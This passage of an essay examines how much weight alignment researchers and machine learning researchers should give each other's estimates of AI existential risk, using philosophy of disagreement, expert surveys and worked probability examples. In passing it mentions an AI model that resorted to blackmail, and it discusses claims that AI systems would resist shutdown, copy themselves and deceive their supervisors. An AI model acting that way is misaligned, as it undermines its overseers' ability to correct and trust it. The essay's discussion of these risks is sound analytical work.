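1. Find the invitation list. Conference authors, people who post preprints, members of a panel and guests at a summit are different populations, and a headline will call all of them "AI experts".
2. Divide completed surveys by invitations, whatever response rate the report gives.
3. Work out how much more likely one side would have to be to answer before the conclusion changed, and then consider whether anything in the invitation could have had that effect.
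4. Write down the outcome, the deadline and any condition in the question. If two surveys differ on one of these, don't subtract one result from the other.
5. Check whether each percentage is a probability or a share of people.
6. Look for the spread as well as the median. A median of 5% could come from a group that agrees on 5%, or from one divided between 0% and 30%.
7. Where respondents wrote their own answers, read the list of categories and add up the neighbouring ones.
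8. See whether the same people, or a random half of them, answered another version of the question. If the answers differ by a factor of two, treat the result as no more precise than that.
9. Go by the date when people answered, not the date of publication.
10. Find out who ran the survey and who paid for it, and apply the other nine checks just as strictly when the result is welcome.

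## Checking that the distrust does not rest on the disagreement itself

An alignment researcher would be assuming the disputed claim if they argued that advanced AI is very dangerous, that machine learning researchers typically put the danger at about 5%, and that these researchers must therefore be poor judges of danger whose estimate can be ignored. Anyone could dismiss any number of people this way, on any subject. A machine learning researcher who thinks the risk is negligible could say that alignment researchers believe in an imaginary danger, so they must be gullible and their belief in it counts for nothing.

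The mistake is easy to miss because part of the reasoning is sound. It is reasonable to trust someone less when they say something improbable. As far as the listener knows, the forecaster from earlier is equally likely to know tomorrow's weather perfectly or to be tossing a coin. It rains on one day in five, and she says "rain". If she knows the weather, she says this on 20% of days, but if she is tossing a coin, she says it on 50%. Her forecast therefore lowers the chance that she knows from 50% to 29%. It also raises the chance of rain from 20% to 43%. Both results come from the same calculation, so the listener can't accept the first and ignore the second.

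People go wrong when they use the forecast twice, because they then count the improbability of rain against the forecaster twice. Suppose the listener first lowers their trust in her to 29% because she forecast rain, and then uses that lower trust to judge how strongly her forecast supports rain. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8 instead of 3, and the chance of rain rises only to 31%.

The listener knew from weather records how often it rains, and the forecaster wouldn't dispute those records. But an alignment researcher's starting estimate of AI risk often comes from the same reasoning that machine learning researchers reject. If that reasoning is faulty, the conclusion that the people who reject it are unreliable is faulty too.

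### The independence principle

The philosopher David Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* proposes a rule, called Independence, against distrusting people just because they disagree with you. When you decide how much someone's opinion on a claim should change yours, you should assess their opinion without relying on the reasoning behind your own view of the claim. Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records at this, but one gets $43 and the other $45. The first can't use the answer $43 as a reason to think the second made a mistake. Each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

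The rule still allows people to favour their own answer. Suppose the first friend has worked the sum out on paper, checked it several times with a calculator and got $43 every time, and the second claims to have done the same and got $45. Most people would stick with their own answer, and Christensen agrees that they should. Two people who have checked so carefully will almost never sincerely disagree, so something strange must have happened, perhaps that one of them is joking or drunk. Each friend can rule out more of these possibilities for themselves than for the other. Either could have written this reasoning down before seeing the bill, because it doesn't depend on the answer being $43.

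That suggests testing distrust about AI risk by asking whether the person could have stated their reason for it before learning which side the other group was on. Most complaints that the two communities make about each other have one version that fails this test and another that might pass.

| Complaint | Circular version | Version that could be independent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers haven't studied the problem | Anyone who had studied it would be worried | Few of them can describe the main arguments when asked |
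| Machine learning researchers are careless about danger | They aren't worried about AI | They overlooked faults in earlier systems that later caused harm |
| Alignment researchers don't understand the technology | Anyone who had trained a model would know it was harmless | They do badly on questions about how training works |
| Alignment researchers are gullible | They believe that AI could kill everyone | They confidently accepted other claims that turned out to be false |

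An independent version can still be false, but someone can check it without first settling how dangerous AI is.

Repeated disagreement is a harder case. Christensen imagines a world in which 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and the other 1% are nearly always wrong. You bought yours from a reliable publisher. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one fact, you should become much less sure of that fact. But if the stranger's almanac contradicts yours on 17 facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly from the bad 1%. You have good reason to think it isn't yours, so you can go back to trusting your almanac, even about the first fact.

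The entries in an almanac are separate facts, but the claims that AI systems would seek power, resist being switched off and deceive their supervisors are closely connected. Someone who rejects one will probably reject the others, so alignment researchers who see critics reject one of their claims after another may be seeing a single disagreement. Even a long run of separate disagreements shows only that one side is badly wrong. Alignment researchers would need their own equivalent of the reliable publisher before they could conclude that it was the critics.

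### How far to move towards an equal

Christensen's rule covers how to assess the other person, but not how far to change your own view afterwards. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) answers that with the equal weight view. Suppose that, before thinking an issue through, you estimate how likely you are to be right if you and a certain person disagree about it. On Elga's view, if you then disagree, that estimate should be your probability that you are right, adjusted for anything you have learned about the circumstances, such as that the other person was exhausted. If you considered them your equal, the probability is 50%. If you expected to be right in four out of five such disagreements, it is 80%.

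Elga defends this with an example about two friends who judge a long series of horse races, never learn the official results, and start out believing that they are equally good judges. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right. After a hundred disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and would conclude that they were the better judge. That is absurd, because neither friend has learned the result of any race. An online forum could make the same mistake if its members counted every dismissal of AI risk as an error and then cited those errors as proof of the experts' poor judgement.

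The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. In one of his examples, which Christensen discusses, two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One correctly arrives at 20% and the other arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, although one reasoned well and the other badly. Kelly also imagines two people who arrive at 70% and 90% from the same evidence. Splitting the difference puts both at 80%, still far from the 20% the evidence supports.

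Christensen agrees that something is wrong with the final opinions in these cases, but doesn't think this refutes the rule. He thinks splitting the difference is the right response to the disagreement, but the disagreement is only one piece of evidence, and the person who misread the original evidence still has reason to go back and correct the mistake. In practice, though, neither person can tell from their own perspective which of them made it.

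Someone who belongs to neither community is in a different position. Christensen considers an outsider who respects both people and can assess the original evidence. The two opinions roughly cancel out, so this outsider should end up below 50%, closer to what the evidence supports. Similarly, a policymaker who has studied the arguments about AI risk can use their own assessment as well as the two groups' opinions.

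The equal weight view seems to require people to give up almost every controversial opinion, since someone intelligent always disagrees. Elga answers this objection with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and much else. If Ann sets aside her opinions on all of these, she has no basis for judging whether Beth is reliable about abortion. So she doesn't regard Beth as an equal and needn't move towards Beth's view. Elga accepts that in practice this means deferring most to people who already agree with you on related matters.

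That reasoning would let each community ignore the other on AI risk. But Christensen doubts that it works even for Ann, who may still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to move weakens gradually as the common ground shrinks. The two AI communities have far more in common than Ann and Beth. They read many of the same experimental results, and most machine learning researchers in ESPAI thought the alignment problem was important. An alignment researcher who would trust a colleague's judgement about whether a training method will work on larger models has an independent reason to respect that colleague's opinion on at least part of the question.

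Philosophers haven't settled how much people should change their confidence when others disagree. According to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025), the view that disagreement should significantly lower one's confidence has had a largely negative reception. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Christensen's wording of his rule but endorses a revised version. Christensen told 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in his own position than he would be if all the excellent philosophers in the field accepted it, though he suspects he is still more confident than that position allows. A reader can leave this dispute open and still refuse to count the disputed claim as evidence against the people who dispute it.

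Some people go further than Elga and defend a strong form of epistemic modesty. On this view, your own reading of the arguments should count for no more than that of anyone else equally qualified, so your final estimate should be whatever the relevant experts would agree on. A modest person distinguishes their impression, which is the probability the arguments suggest to them, from the estimate they reach after allowing for what everyone else thinks. An alignment researcher could have an impression of 40% and still base their plans on 10%. They would do best to publish the 40%, because if everyone published estimates that already included other people's, the same opinions would be counted many times.

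Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks that how far to trust a field depends on its incentives. An outsider is unlikely to find a mistake that the experts have missed if anyone who found it could profit by correcting it. But a mistake that nobody would gain by correcting may last for years, and an outsider may be able to see it.

Bad incentives are the right kind of reason to distrust a field, because someone can examine them without assuming that AI is dangerous. This reason is also easy to abuse, since nearly every field has some bad incentives and the critic's own may be no better. An alignment researcher who distrusts machine learning researchers for this reason would have to show that they would gain little by publishing good evidence of catastrophic risk. That is harder to argue now that 8% of the papers at the leading conferences are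 about safety.

### Whether AI risk falls within machine learning expertise

A modest person also has to decide who the experts are. Alvin Goldman proposed five signs that a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) lists them as skill in argument, agreement from other experts, the approval of people qualified to judge expertise, freedom from interests and biases, and a good track record.

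Levy argues that novices can't apply these signs well enough to settle a lasting dispute. The person who argues better may just be a practised debater. Agreement among experts counts for less if they are copying one another, and it takes inside knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance on colleagues from groupthink. Credentials don't help much when both sides have them, as both sides do in AI. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, shared their Turing Award with LeCun, who dismisses the risk. Levy concludes that people mostly use the signs to extend their existing trust to new sources.

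He is probably right that a novice can't use Goldman's signs to tell which side is right. But deciding how much to update is easier. The reader needs only a rough idea of whether a group's opinions vary with the truth, and can give both groups some weight. A record of predictions that anyone can check may be enough for that, even if it can't show who is right about AI risk.

Levy also draws on the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, who calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement on matters outside their own field. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. They point out that many questions require evidence and methods from several fields, so an expert who uses only one of those fields risks trespassing on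 the others. Reasoning skill carries over to new subjects, but less well the further they are from the expert's own field.

Existential risk from AI is a question of this kind. Machine learning researchers are the obvious people to ask whether a training method will produce a system that does what its developers want. But whether such a system could overpower people who tried to stop it also depends on computer security, biology and military matters. How governments would respond to an early warning is a political question. A machine learning researcher who says somebody would simply switch a dangerous system off is partly making a claim about institutions, on which they have no special authority.

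Alignment researchers mostly have no special authority on institutions either, so "it's outside their field" is a reason to give less weight to both groups' overall probabilities and more to each group's opinions on the parts it knows. For example, asking a machine learning researcher how likely a system trained by current methods is to develop goals its developers didn't intend would be more useful than asking how likely humanity is to survive.

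### Whether the people who dismiss the risk know the arguments

Ignorance of the arguments would be an independent reason for distrust, because someone can test for it without deciding whether the arguments are good. The best evidence for it is Field's finding that people who knew fewer safety concepts were less concerned, but the weight of that finding depends heavily on who was in the sample. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn connections. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. Members of such a programme are likely to be worried about AI before they apply and to learn the field's vocabulary there.

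Safety researchers could account for much of the link between familiarity and concern, though they made up only about 9% of those who gave their occupation. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, which seems plausible, the difference between them and the rest would by itself produce a correlation between 0.15 and 0.2. Field found a correlation of 0.23. So the survey could have shown most of the link even if familiarity made almost no difference among ordinary machine learning researchers.

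Testing people on vocabulary may also make them look more ignorant than they are. Many of Field's respondents seem to have met the ideas without the jargon. While 63% didn't know what "instrumental convergence" meant, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term describes. Academics averaged 3.35 on that statement and safety researchers 3.71, which is not a big difference. And 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

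ESPAI provides a different test, because respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. AI Impacts put people in this group only if they said they couldn't remember thinking about the subject, or that it had come up in conversation a few times. If ignorance made people dismiss the risk, this group's median should have been lower.

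This result has weaknesses too. Rounding could hide a modest difference between the groups, and people can think about a subject without reading the best arguments about it. When someone who can't remember thinking about a question answers 5%, they may mean only "probably not". That is a fair reason to give the answer less weight, but it applies equally to uninformed people who answered 50%.

Even if researchers who have studied the arguments are more concerned, studying may not be what made them so. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear a one-minute summary of the case for AI risk, and 200 find it plausible. Half of those 200 go on to study it properly, but only 5% of the other 800 do, and nobody ever changes their mind. Of the 140 who studied it, 100 are worried, or 71%, compared with 12% of those who didn't. An alignment researcher who saw these figures might wrongly conclude that studying the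 arguments had convinced people.

To distinguish learning from self-selection, someone would have to get people who hadn't chosen to study the arguments to do so, and then see whether their opinions changed. Field's readings were too short to settle the question.

### Whether alignment researchers selected themselves

Self-selection also gives machine learning researchers an independent reason to discount alignment researchers' near-agreement. In the example above, a survey of everyone who had studied the arguments would have found a large majority worried, whether or not the arguments were good. The number of alignment researchers who accept the case for AI risk is therefore weak evidence for it. It would be more informative to know whether people who joined the field for some other reason, or who started out sceptical, came to accept the case.

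Self-selection reduces the value of the experts' agreement, but it doesn't show that their expertise is worthless. A critic would need to find fault with their methods to show that. Ballantyne and Dunning mention astrologers, who have skills that other people lack. Scientifically informed outsiders can still reasonably overrule them, because those outsiders have grounds to think that astrology doesn't work. Some critics see alignment research in much the same way.

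*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025) comes close to this. The three founders of the AI company Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, wrote it in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by current methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues describe the book's method as closer to theology than to science. According to them, the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. If an AI behaves badly, that counts as support for the theory, and if it behaves well, it may only be pretending.

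They also look at the six kinds of evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer in an online appendix, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail and another that praised Hitler. They reply that these behaviours are all recognisably human, and so don't support a theory of alien drives.

Part of this criticism does not depend on whether AI is dangerous. Anyone can check whether a community makes predictions that could fail, and whether it changes its mind when those predictions fail. Other parts depend on the disputed question. Barnett and colleagues argue, for example, that training a neural network resembles human learning more than evolution, and that developers will be able to make AI safe by fixing problems as they arise. These may be good arguments, but distrusting alignment researchers for rejecting them is again circular.

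One reader of the essay replied that some dangers wouldn't show up until systems were very capable, so a lack of evidence from weaker ones proves little. That is a fair point about the danger, but it also means the case rests more on long chains of argument, and outsiders have some reason to be wary of a community that relies on them.

The essay is also about two unusually pessimistic authors. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that no single text unites the AI safety community. In the 2023 project described below, people worried about AI named findings that would make them less worried, such as evaluators failing to find dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030. The charge that the theory is untestable applies much less strongly to these people, if at all.

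### People who know the arguments and still disagree

If ignorance explained why people dismiss AI risk, few people who knew the arguments well would be optimistic. In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed four people who knew the arguments and expected things to turn out well without special effort. They were the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and the technical AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. Shah later summarised the interviews in the Alignment Newsletter.

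All four were unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought that sudden jumps in AI's abilities were unlikely. They also expected the problem to become easier to solve as people learned more about it, and thought that machine learning researchers would try to solve it once the evidence was clear. Hanson thought that AI might take centuries to reach human level, which looks much less plausible now. Gleave thought there was about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as the most pessimistic researchers believed.

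Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, which is not quite the same as a 10% chance of catastrophe. These estimates are old and may have changed, but they show that a person could understand the case for AI risk thoroughly and still be much closer to the typical machine learning researcher's 5% than to Yampolskiy's 99%.

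The interviews can't show how common such people were, because AI Impacts chose the four for their optimism. Even informed optimists gave figures of around 10%, twice the median in ESPAI, so knowing the arguments may explain some of the gap between the communities.

Shah said he was optimistic mostly because the arguments for doom weren't watertight and because there would be warning signs that machine learning researchers wouldn't ignore. His biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was that he thought gradual progress in AI much more likely than a sudden jump. He thought they probably also disagreed about whether machine learning researchers would solve the problems or only patch them. Someone who thinks machine learning researchers are careless will expect them to build more dangerous systems and will also give less weight to their reassurances. Both steps may be reasonable,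 but they depend on the same judgement, so if it is wrong, that person's estimate of AI risk will be too high for two reasons.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more demanding test. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk, and all were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

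At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. If both sides had moved to the midpoint of their starting estimates, they would have ended at about 12.5%. Some of this small movement had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

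Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance can't easily explain why the gap remained after all this. But the project doesn't show that debate never works. The organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. Most of the sceptics were also generalist forecasters, whose estimates were far below those of typical machine learning researchers, and those researchers might have responded differently.

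The organisers also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even learning that answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Evidence that would persuade one side might also do little for the other, because the sceptics said that a real demonstration would move them more than a theoretical argument, while the concerned group was more interested in progress on alignment research.

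The concerned group and the sceptics agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at almost all economically valuable thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years. They differed most over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

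Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main remaining disputes: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Machine learning researchers have relevant expertise on the first two, but much less on the others. More general differences lay behind these disputes. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps, whereas the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

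Participants on both sides also said that one of the most informative things they could learn would be whether their peers had changed their minds. That may be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably seen new evidence. But it also means the members of each group partly rely on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

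Anyone who wants to discount a critic for not knowing the arguments can test this by asking the critic to state them in a way that the arguments' supporters would accept. The sceptics in this project could do that, and they still put the risk at 0.12%.

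## Telling an uninformative group from a misleading one

An alignment researcher who has good independent reasons to distrust machine learning researchers' judgement about AI risk still has to decide whether to ignore their dismissals or treat them as a sign that the danger is real. A worthless opinion isn't evidence for either side. But it is easy to slide from ignoring the dismissals to treating them as a sign of danger, because both responses start from the thought that the group's opinion is worthless.

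### Bad reasons for a belief

Yudkowsky made this point in a 2007 post called "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence", and again in a 2011 article with the same title. In one of his examples, many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers. That would count against the existence of aliens only if flying-saucer cults were less likely to exist in a universe with aliens than in one without, perhaps because the aliens suppressed them. If the cults are equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and their existence doesn't change the probability of aliens.

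When Econlib (2011), an economics site, reposted the flying-saucer sentence, one reader objected that the cultists are a reason to doubt reports of sightings, since the witnesses are probably cultists. Another agreed but pointed out that this is no reason to doubt that aliens exist. If an astronomer found signs of life on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti, "UFO cultists are nuts" would not count against the finding. Similarly, some people fear AI because of a film, and others dismiss the danger because a chatbot once gave them a silly answer, but neither group's reasons are evidence about how dangerous AI is.

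LessWrong's short reference page *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* adds that someone who answers true-or-false questions at random will still get half of them right. Bad reasoning doesn't produce "antitrue" conclusions that other people can negate to find the truth. Yudkowsky compares it to a car with a broken engine, which can't drive backwards at 200 miles an hour no matter how badly the engine is broken.

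### Taking back support

The blogger Scott Alexander thought Yudkowsky had put this too strongly. His *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* (2011) describes "popular claims", which people tend to assert whether or not they are true, for example because the claims flatter their group. We normally assume that someone who asserts something surprising has evidence for it. If we learn that the assertion is a popular claim, we lose that reason to believe it.

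Alexander gives the example of two respected archaeologists, both Mormons. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans are descended from ancient Israelites, which Mormons already have a religious motive to believe. The other claims to have evidence that Zulus are descended from Australian Aboriginal people. The claims sound equally unlikely, but Alexander would pay more attention to the second because the archaeologist has no obvious motive for making it. If he then learned that many Mormons interpret their scripture as saying the same about Zulus, he would lose much of his interest.

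Suppose he starts by giving the Zulu claim a 1% chance, and thinks the archaeologist is 20 times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. Her paper raises the chance to about 17%. If he then learns that she would have published it either way, the ratio falls to 1 and the chance returns to 1%. Learning of her bad reasons can cancel the increase from her paper but, as Alexander says, can't lower the chance below the prior.

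Suppose an alignment researcher's own reading of the arguments suggested a 30% risk, but they lowered this to 20% because so many machine learning researchers dismissed it. If they later find that those researchers would have dismissed it whatever the facts, they should go back to 30%. This only undoes the earlier adjustment. Treating the dismissals as a sign of danger would mean going above 30%, which they have no reason to do. An alignment researcher who never lowered their estimate should leave it unchanged.

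A reader of Alexander's post pointed out a related way for a claim's probability to fall below its prior. If many people badly want to find evidence for a claim and find very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist, and this counts against the claim even if their reasons for searching were bad. The argument applies to both AI communities. Critics of AI risk would presumably like to show that advanced AI will be safe, and they have produced little scholarly work that tries to. But most of them haven't looked very hard, so this is weak evidence of danger. Alignment researchers have looked much harder for signs of danger, and it is fair to ask how much they should have found by now if they are right.

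### Unreliable and anti-reliable people

The philosopher Adam Piovarchy turned Yudkowsky's slogan into a more explicit principle. According to Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, people can rarely, if ever, improve their beliefs simply by doing the opposite of those they find immoral or unreliable. (Some of his examples came from Yudkowsky, who declined an offer to be listed as co-author, so the two aren't independent witnesses.)

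Piovarchy also separates unreliable people, whose opinions are uninformative, from anti-reliable people, who are consistently wrong. Someone who calls every coin toss wrongly is as useful as someone who is right every time, and more useful than someone who is right 90% of the time. He thinks unreliable people are common and anti-reliable people are extremely rare, and that we often mistake unreliable people for anti-reliable ones.

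He explains one cause of the mistake with a die. Peter predicts that it will land on 3. If you bet on "not 3", you will win five times out of six. You may think you are profiting from Peter's bad judgement, but you would win just as often by betting against any other number. Similarly, if a researcher predicts that AI will surpass humans in a particular year, someone who knows nothing about AI will probably win by betting against that year.

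Now suppose Peter really is anti-reliable, so that when he says 3, the die never lands on 3. His prediction is only slightly useful, because it raises the chance of each other face from one in six to one in five. A well-calibrated forecaster who was more than 20% confident in a 4 would help you more. Most questions have many more wrong answers than right ones, so ruling out one wrong answer usually helps little. If machine learning researchers were certain to be wrong about the best way to make an AI system safe, we would still have to find out which of the other ways works.

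The other cause is that we remember how people do on open-ended questions. A person who knows very little will get almost none of them right, but would get about half of a true-or-false test right by guessing. Piovarchy therefore recommends being very slow to call a group anti-reliable unless someone has seen it do worse than chance.

### When there are only two answers

The argument about the die is much weaker when a question has only two answers. If machine learning researchers were always wrong about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, we could work out the right answer from theirs. Piovarchy accepts this, so his case depends on the claim that almost no one is anti-reliable.

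His main reason is that being wrong every time requires as much sensitivity to the evidence as being right every time. Being always wrong is probably harder, because people can't simply decide to believe things they think are false, and they need many true beliefs in daily life. When someone does seem to be anti-reliable, their errors usually depend on a reliable source. Piovarchy imagines Charles, a university security guard who attends scientists' talks and believes the opposite of whatever they say, because he thinks they are part of a conspiracy. You could learn a lot by disbelieving Charles, but only because the scientists are usually right, and it would be better to ask them.

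Someone in the AI debate could be like Charles, such as a professor who automatically rejects whatever alignment researchers say. The professor would be anti-reliable if the researchers were usually right. But a listener who already knows what the researchers think learns nothing more from the professor. A listener who treats the professor's rejection as further evidence of danger is counting the researchers' opinion twice.

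Reversing a group's answers can also lead to contradictions. Most ESPAI respondents would say no if asked whether the chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 10%. Most would also say no if asked whether it is below 0.1%. Reversing both answers would imply that the chance is both at least 10% and below 0.1%. To avoid this, you would have to choose which answer to reverse, probably based on what you already believed about the risk.

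Piovarchy allows that some questions commonly mislead people. Reno, Nevada, is west of Los Angeles, but many people would say it is east, because Nevada is east of California. Ignorant people would score well below half on a quiz made up of such questions, because somebody who knew the answers chose the questions. People would have said "east" whether or not it was true of Reno, so their answer isn't evidence either way unless you know that the question is a trick. Nobody could have chosen AI risk as a trick question, because nobody knows the answer.

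### Whether unwelcome agreement is evidence

Joshua Blanchard and Neil Levy, two philosophers whom Piovarchy criticises, are more willing to learn from people they distrust. They discuss what to do when such people share your belief. This bears on dismissals of AI risk because, if a group's agreement with a claim is evidence against the claim, the group's rejection of the claim should be evidence for it.

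Blanchard (2020), in *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, imagines that you favour admitting more refugees but have come to believe from the news that refugees commit more crimes than citizens. You then meet a white nationalist who believes the same. This agreement could be evidence that your belief is false. It could also suggest that you reached the belief by a faulty process, that you share a moral vice with the white nationalist, or that you have missed something important about what is at stake. Only the first is reversal. Blanchard thinks reversal applies if the other person is wrong about such matters well over half the time. Since we can rarely measure how unreliable someone is, he thinks a salient possibility that they are usually wrong is enough to warrant concern.

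The possibility that a forecaster is anti-reliable can weaken her forecast without reversing it. Suppose an informative forecaster says "rain" before 75% of wet days and 25% of dry ones, while an anti-reliable one says it before 25% of wet days and 75% of dry ones. A listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that a forecaster is anti-reliable, and that she is otherwise informative, should expect her to say "rain" before 70% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. She is then 2.3 times as likely to say it before a wet day as before a dry one, compared with 3 times if she were certain to be informative. In this example, the listener should treat her forecast of rain as evidence against rain only if he thinks she is more likely to be anti-reliable than informative.

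Another of Blanchard's examples shows how easy it is to confuse the two. You work out that 35 + 15 = 50, and someone who gets simple sums wrong 95% of the time agrees. Their agreement can be evidence that you are right, because a sum has many possible wrong answers. If this person's wrong answers are spread evenly over 95 numbers, they would say 50 on 5% of occasions if it were right and on 1% if it were wrong, so their agreement is five times as likely if you are right. Blanchard, however, says that it is perhaps some evidence that you are wrong, though your own calculation easily outweighs it.

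His better example is a calculator that really is anti-reliable, but only because someone programmed it to make the mistakes people commonly make. Suppose it makes the most common mistake in a certain sum 60% of the time and otherwise gets the sum right. If you might have made that mistake too, the calculator is more likely to agree with you if you did (60%) than if you got the sum right (40%), so its agreement should lower your confidence.

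Blanchard doesn't provide a test for when agreement should worry us, so Levy (2020), in *When Is Company Unwelcome?*, proposes one. Agreement should worry us if the others' belief seems to express the traits that make us distrust them, or if we may have acquired the belief by the same unreliable route. Liu, who keeps his eggs in the fridge, needn't worry that the leader of a white supremacist militia does too. Jo, who thinks Covid lockdowns cause more deaths than they prevent, has more reason to worry when she finds that most people who agree with her are Trump supporters whose views she rejects. They may believe it because they care too little about the deaths of older people, and she can't be certain that she cares enough. Nnedi, who is new to the country, believes that a drug works against Covid because the president said so. She should worry when she learns that most others who believe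 it also got it from him, and trust him only because of values she finds reprehensible.

Levy's test is useful for people on either side of the AI debate. Someone who thinks the risk is small because an AI company's chief scientist said so might discover that the scientist's other followers mostly own shares in the company. Someone who is worried because of a forum post might discover that its other readers trust the author only because they admire him. Each should then check whether the source deserves their trust. If it doesn't, they should stop counting its claim as evidence, as Alexander does with the second archaeologist. Levy's cases don't give them a reason to believe the opposite.

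Piovarchy thinks much of the appeal of these cases comes from what people outside the distrusted group believe. To know that a belief is found mainly among people with some bad trait, you must also know that people without the trait mostly reject it. Their rejection is evidence in its own right, and may be the only evidence these cases provide. If the only people who dismissed the risk were paid by AI companies, everyone else would be worried, and we could count their worry directly without reversing anyone's opinion.

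He also quotes an objection from the philosopher Alex Worsnip about unanimous populations. Suppose 1,000 researchers include 250 whose judgement you distrust so much that you treat their opinion as evidence for the opposite. You would then have to be less confident that AI was safe if all 1,000 said so than if the 250 said it was dangerous and the other 750 said it was safe. This seems absurd, since nobody disagrees in the first case.

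The objection doesn't prove that reversal is always a mistake. If three friends recommend a used car, a dishonest dealer's opinion might well count in reverse. You might worry more if he recommends the car too than if he tries to steer you away from it. But you know the dealer knows his cars, and you know which ones he wants to get rid of. To treat the 250 researchers like the dealer, you would need to know something similar about them.

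### Thinking of yourself as anti-reliable

Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue in "I Can't Believe I'm Stupid" that it is never rational to believe that you are an anti-expert, because the belief undermines itself. Suppose a researcher is confident that AI is safe, and also believes that whatever they are confident about on this subject is false. The second belief is a reason to give up the first. If they then become confident that AI is dangerous, they have the same reason to give that up. They can settle only by having no confident opinion, and then they are no longer an anti-expert.

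*Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito, 2010) disputes the claim that it is never rational to consider oneself an anti-expert, and describes cases in which doing so makes real people more rational. For example, a driver who has noticed that her hunches at junctions are usually wrong might do well to turn the other way. But she is then using her hunch as evidence for the opposite turn, and that turn is the one she favors in her considered opinion.

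If a group saw good evidence that it was anti-reliable, we would expect its members to change their minds. So a group could stay anti-reliable only on a subject where the answers come slowly or not at all. Because existential risk is such a subject, we can't assume that machine learning researchers would have noticed if they were anti-reliable about it. The same is true of alignment researchers.

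### What could make researchers anti-reliable about AI risk

If machine learning researchers would dismiss the risk 90% of the time whether or not it was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their dismissal shouldn't change anyone's estimate. They are anti-reliable only if they are more likely to dismiss the risk when it is real. That could happen if more powerful systems bring both more risk and more money, and the money makes researchers reluctant to admit the risk.

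Suppose this means that they would dismiss the risk 60% of the time if it were real and 50% of the time if it weren't. A dismissal would then have a likelihood ratio of 60/50, or 1.2, in favour of danger, and would raise the estimated probability that the risk is real from 20% to 23%. The table compares this with three other possibilities, each starting from 20%.

| Dismiss the risk if it is real | Dismiss the risk if it isn't real | Estimate after a dismissal | Estimate after an endorsement |
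|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% | 24% |
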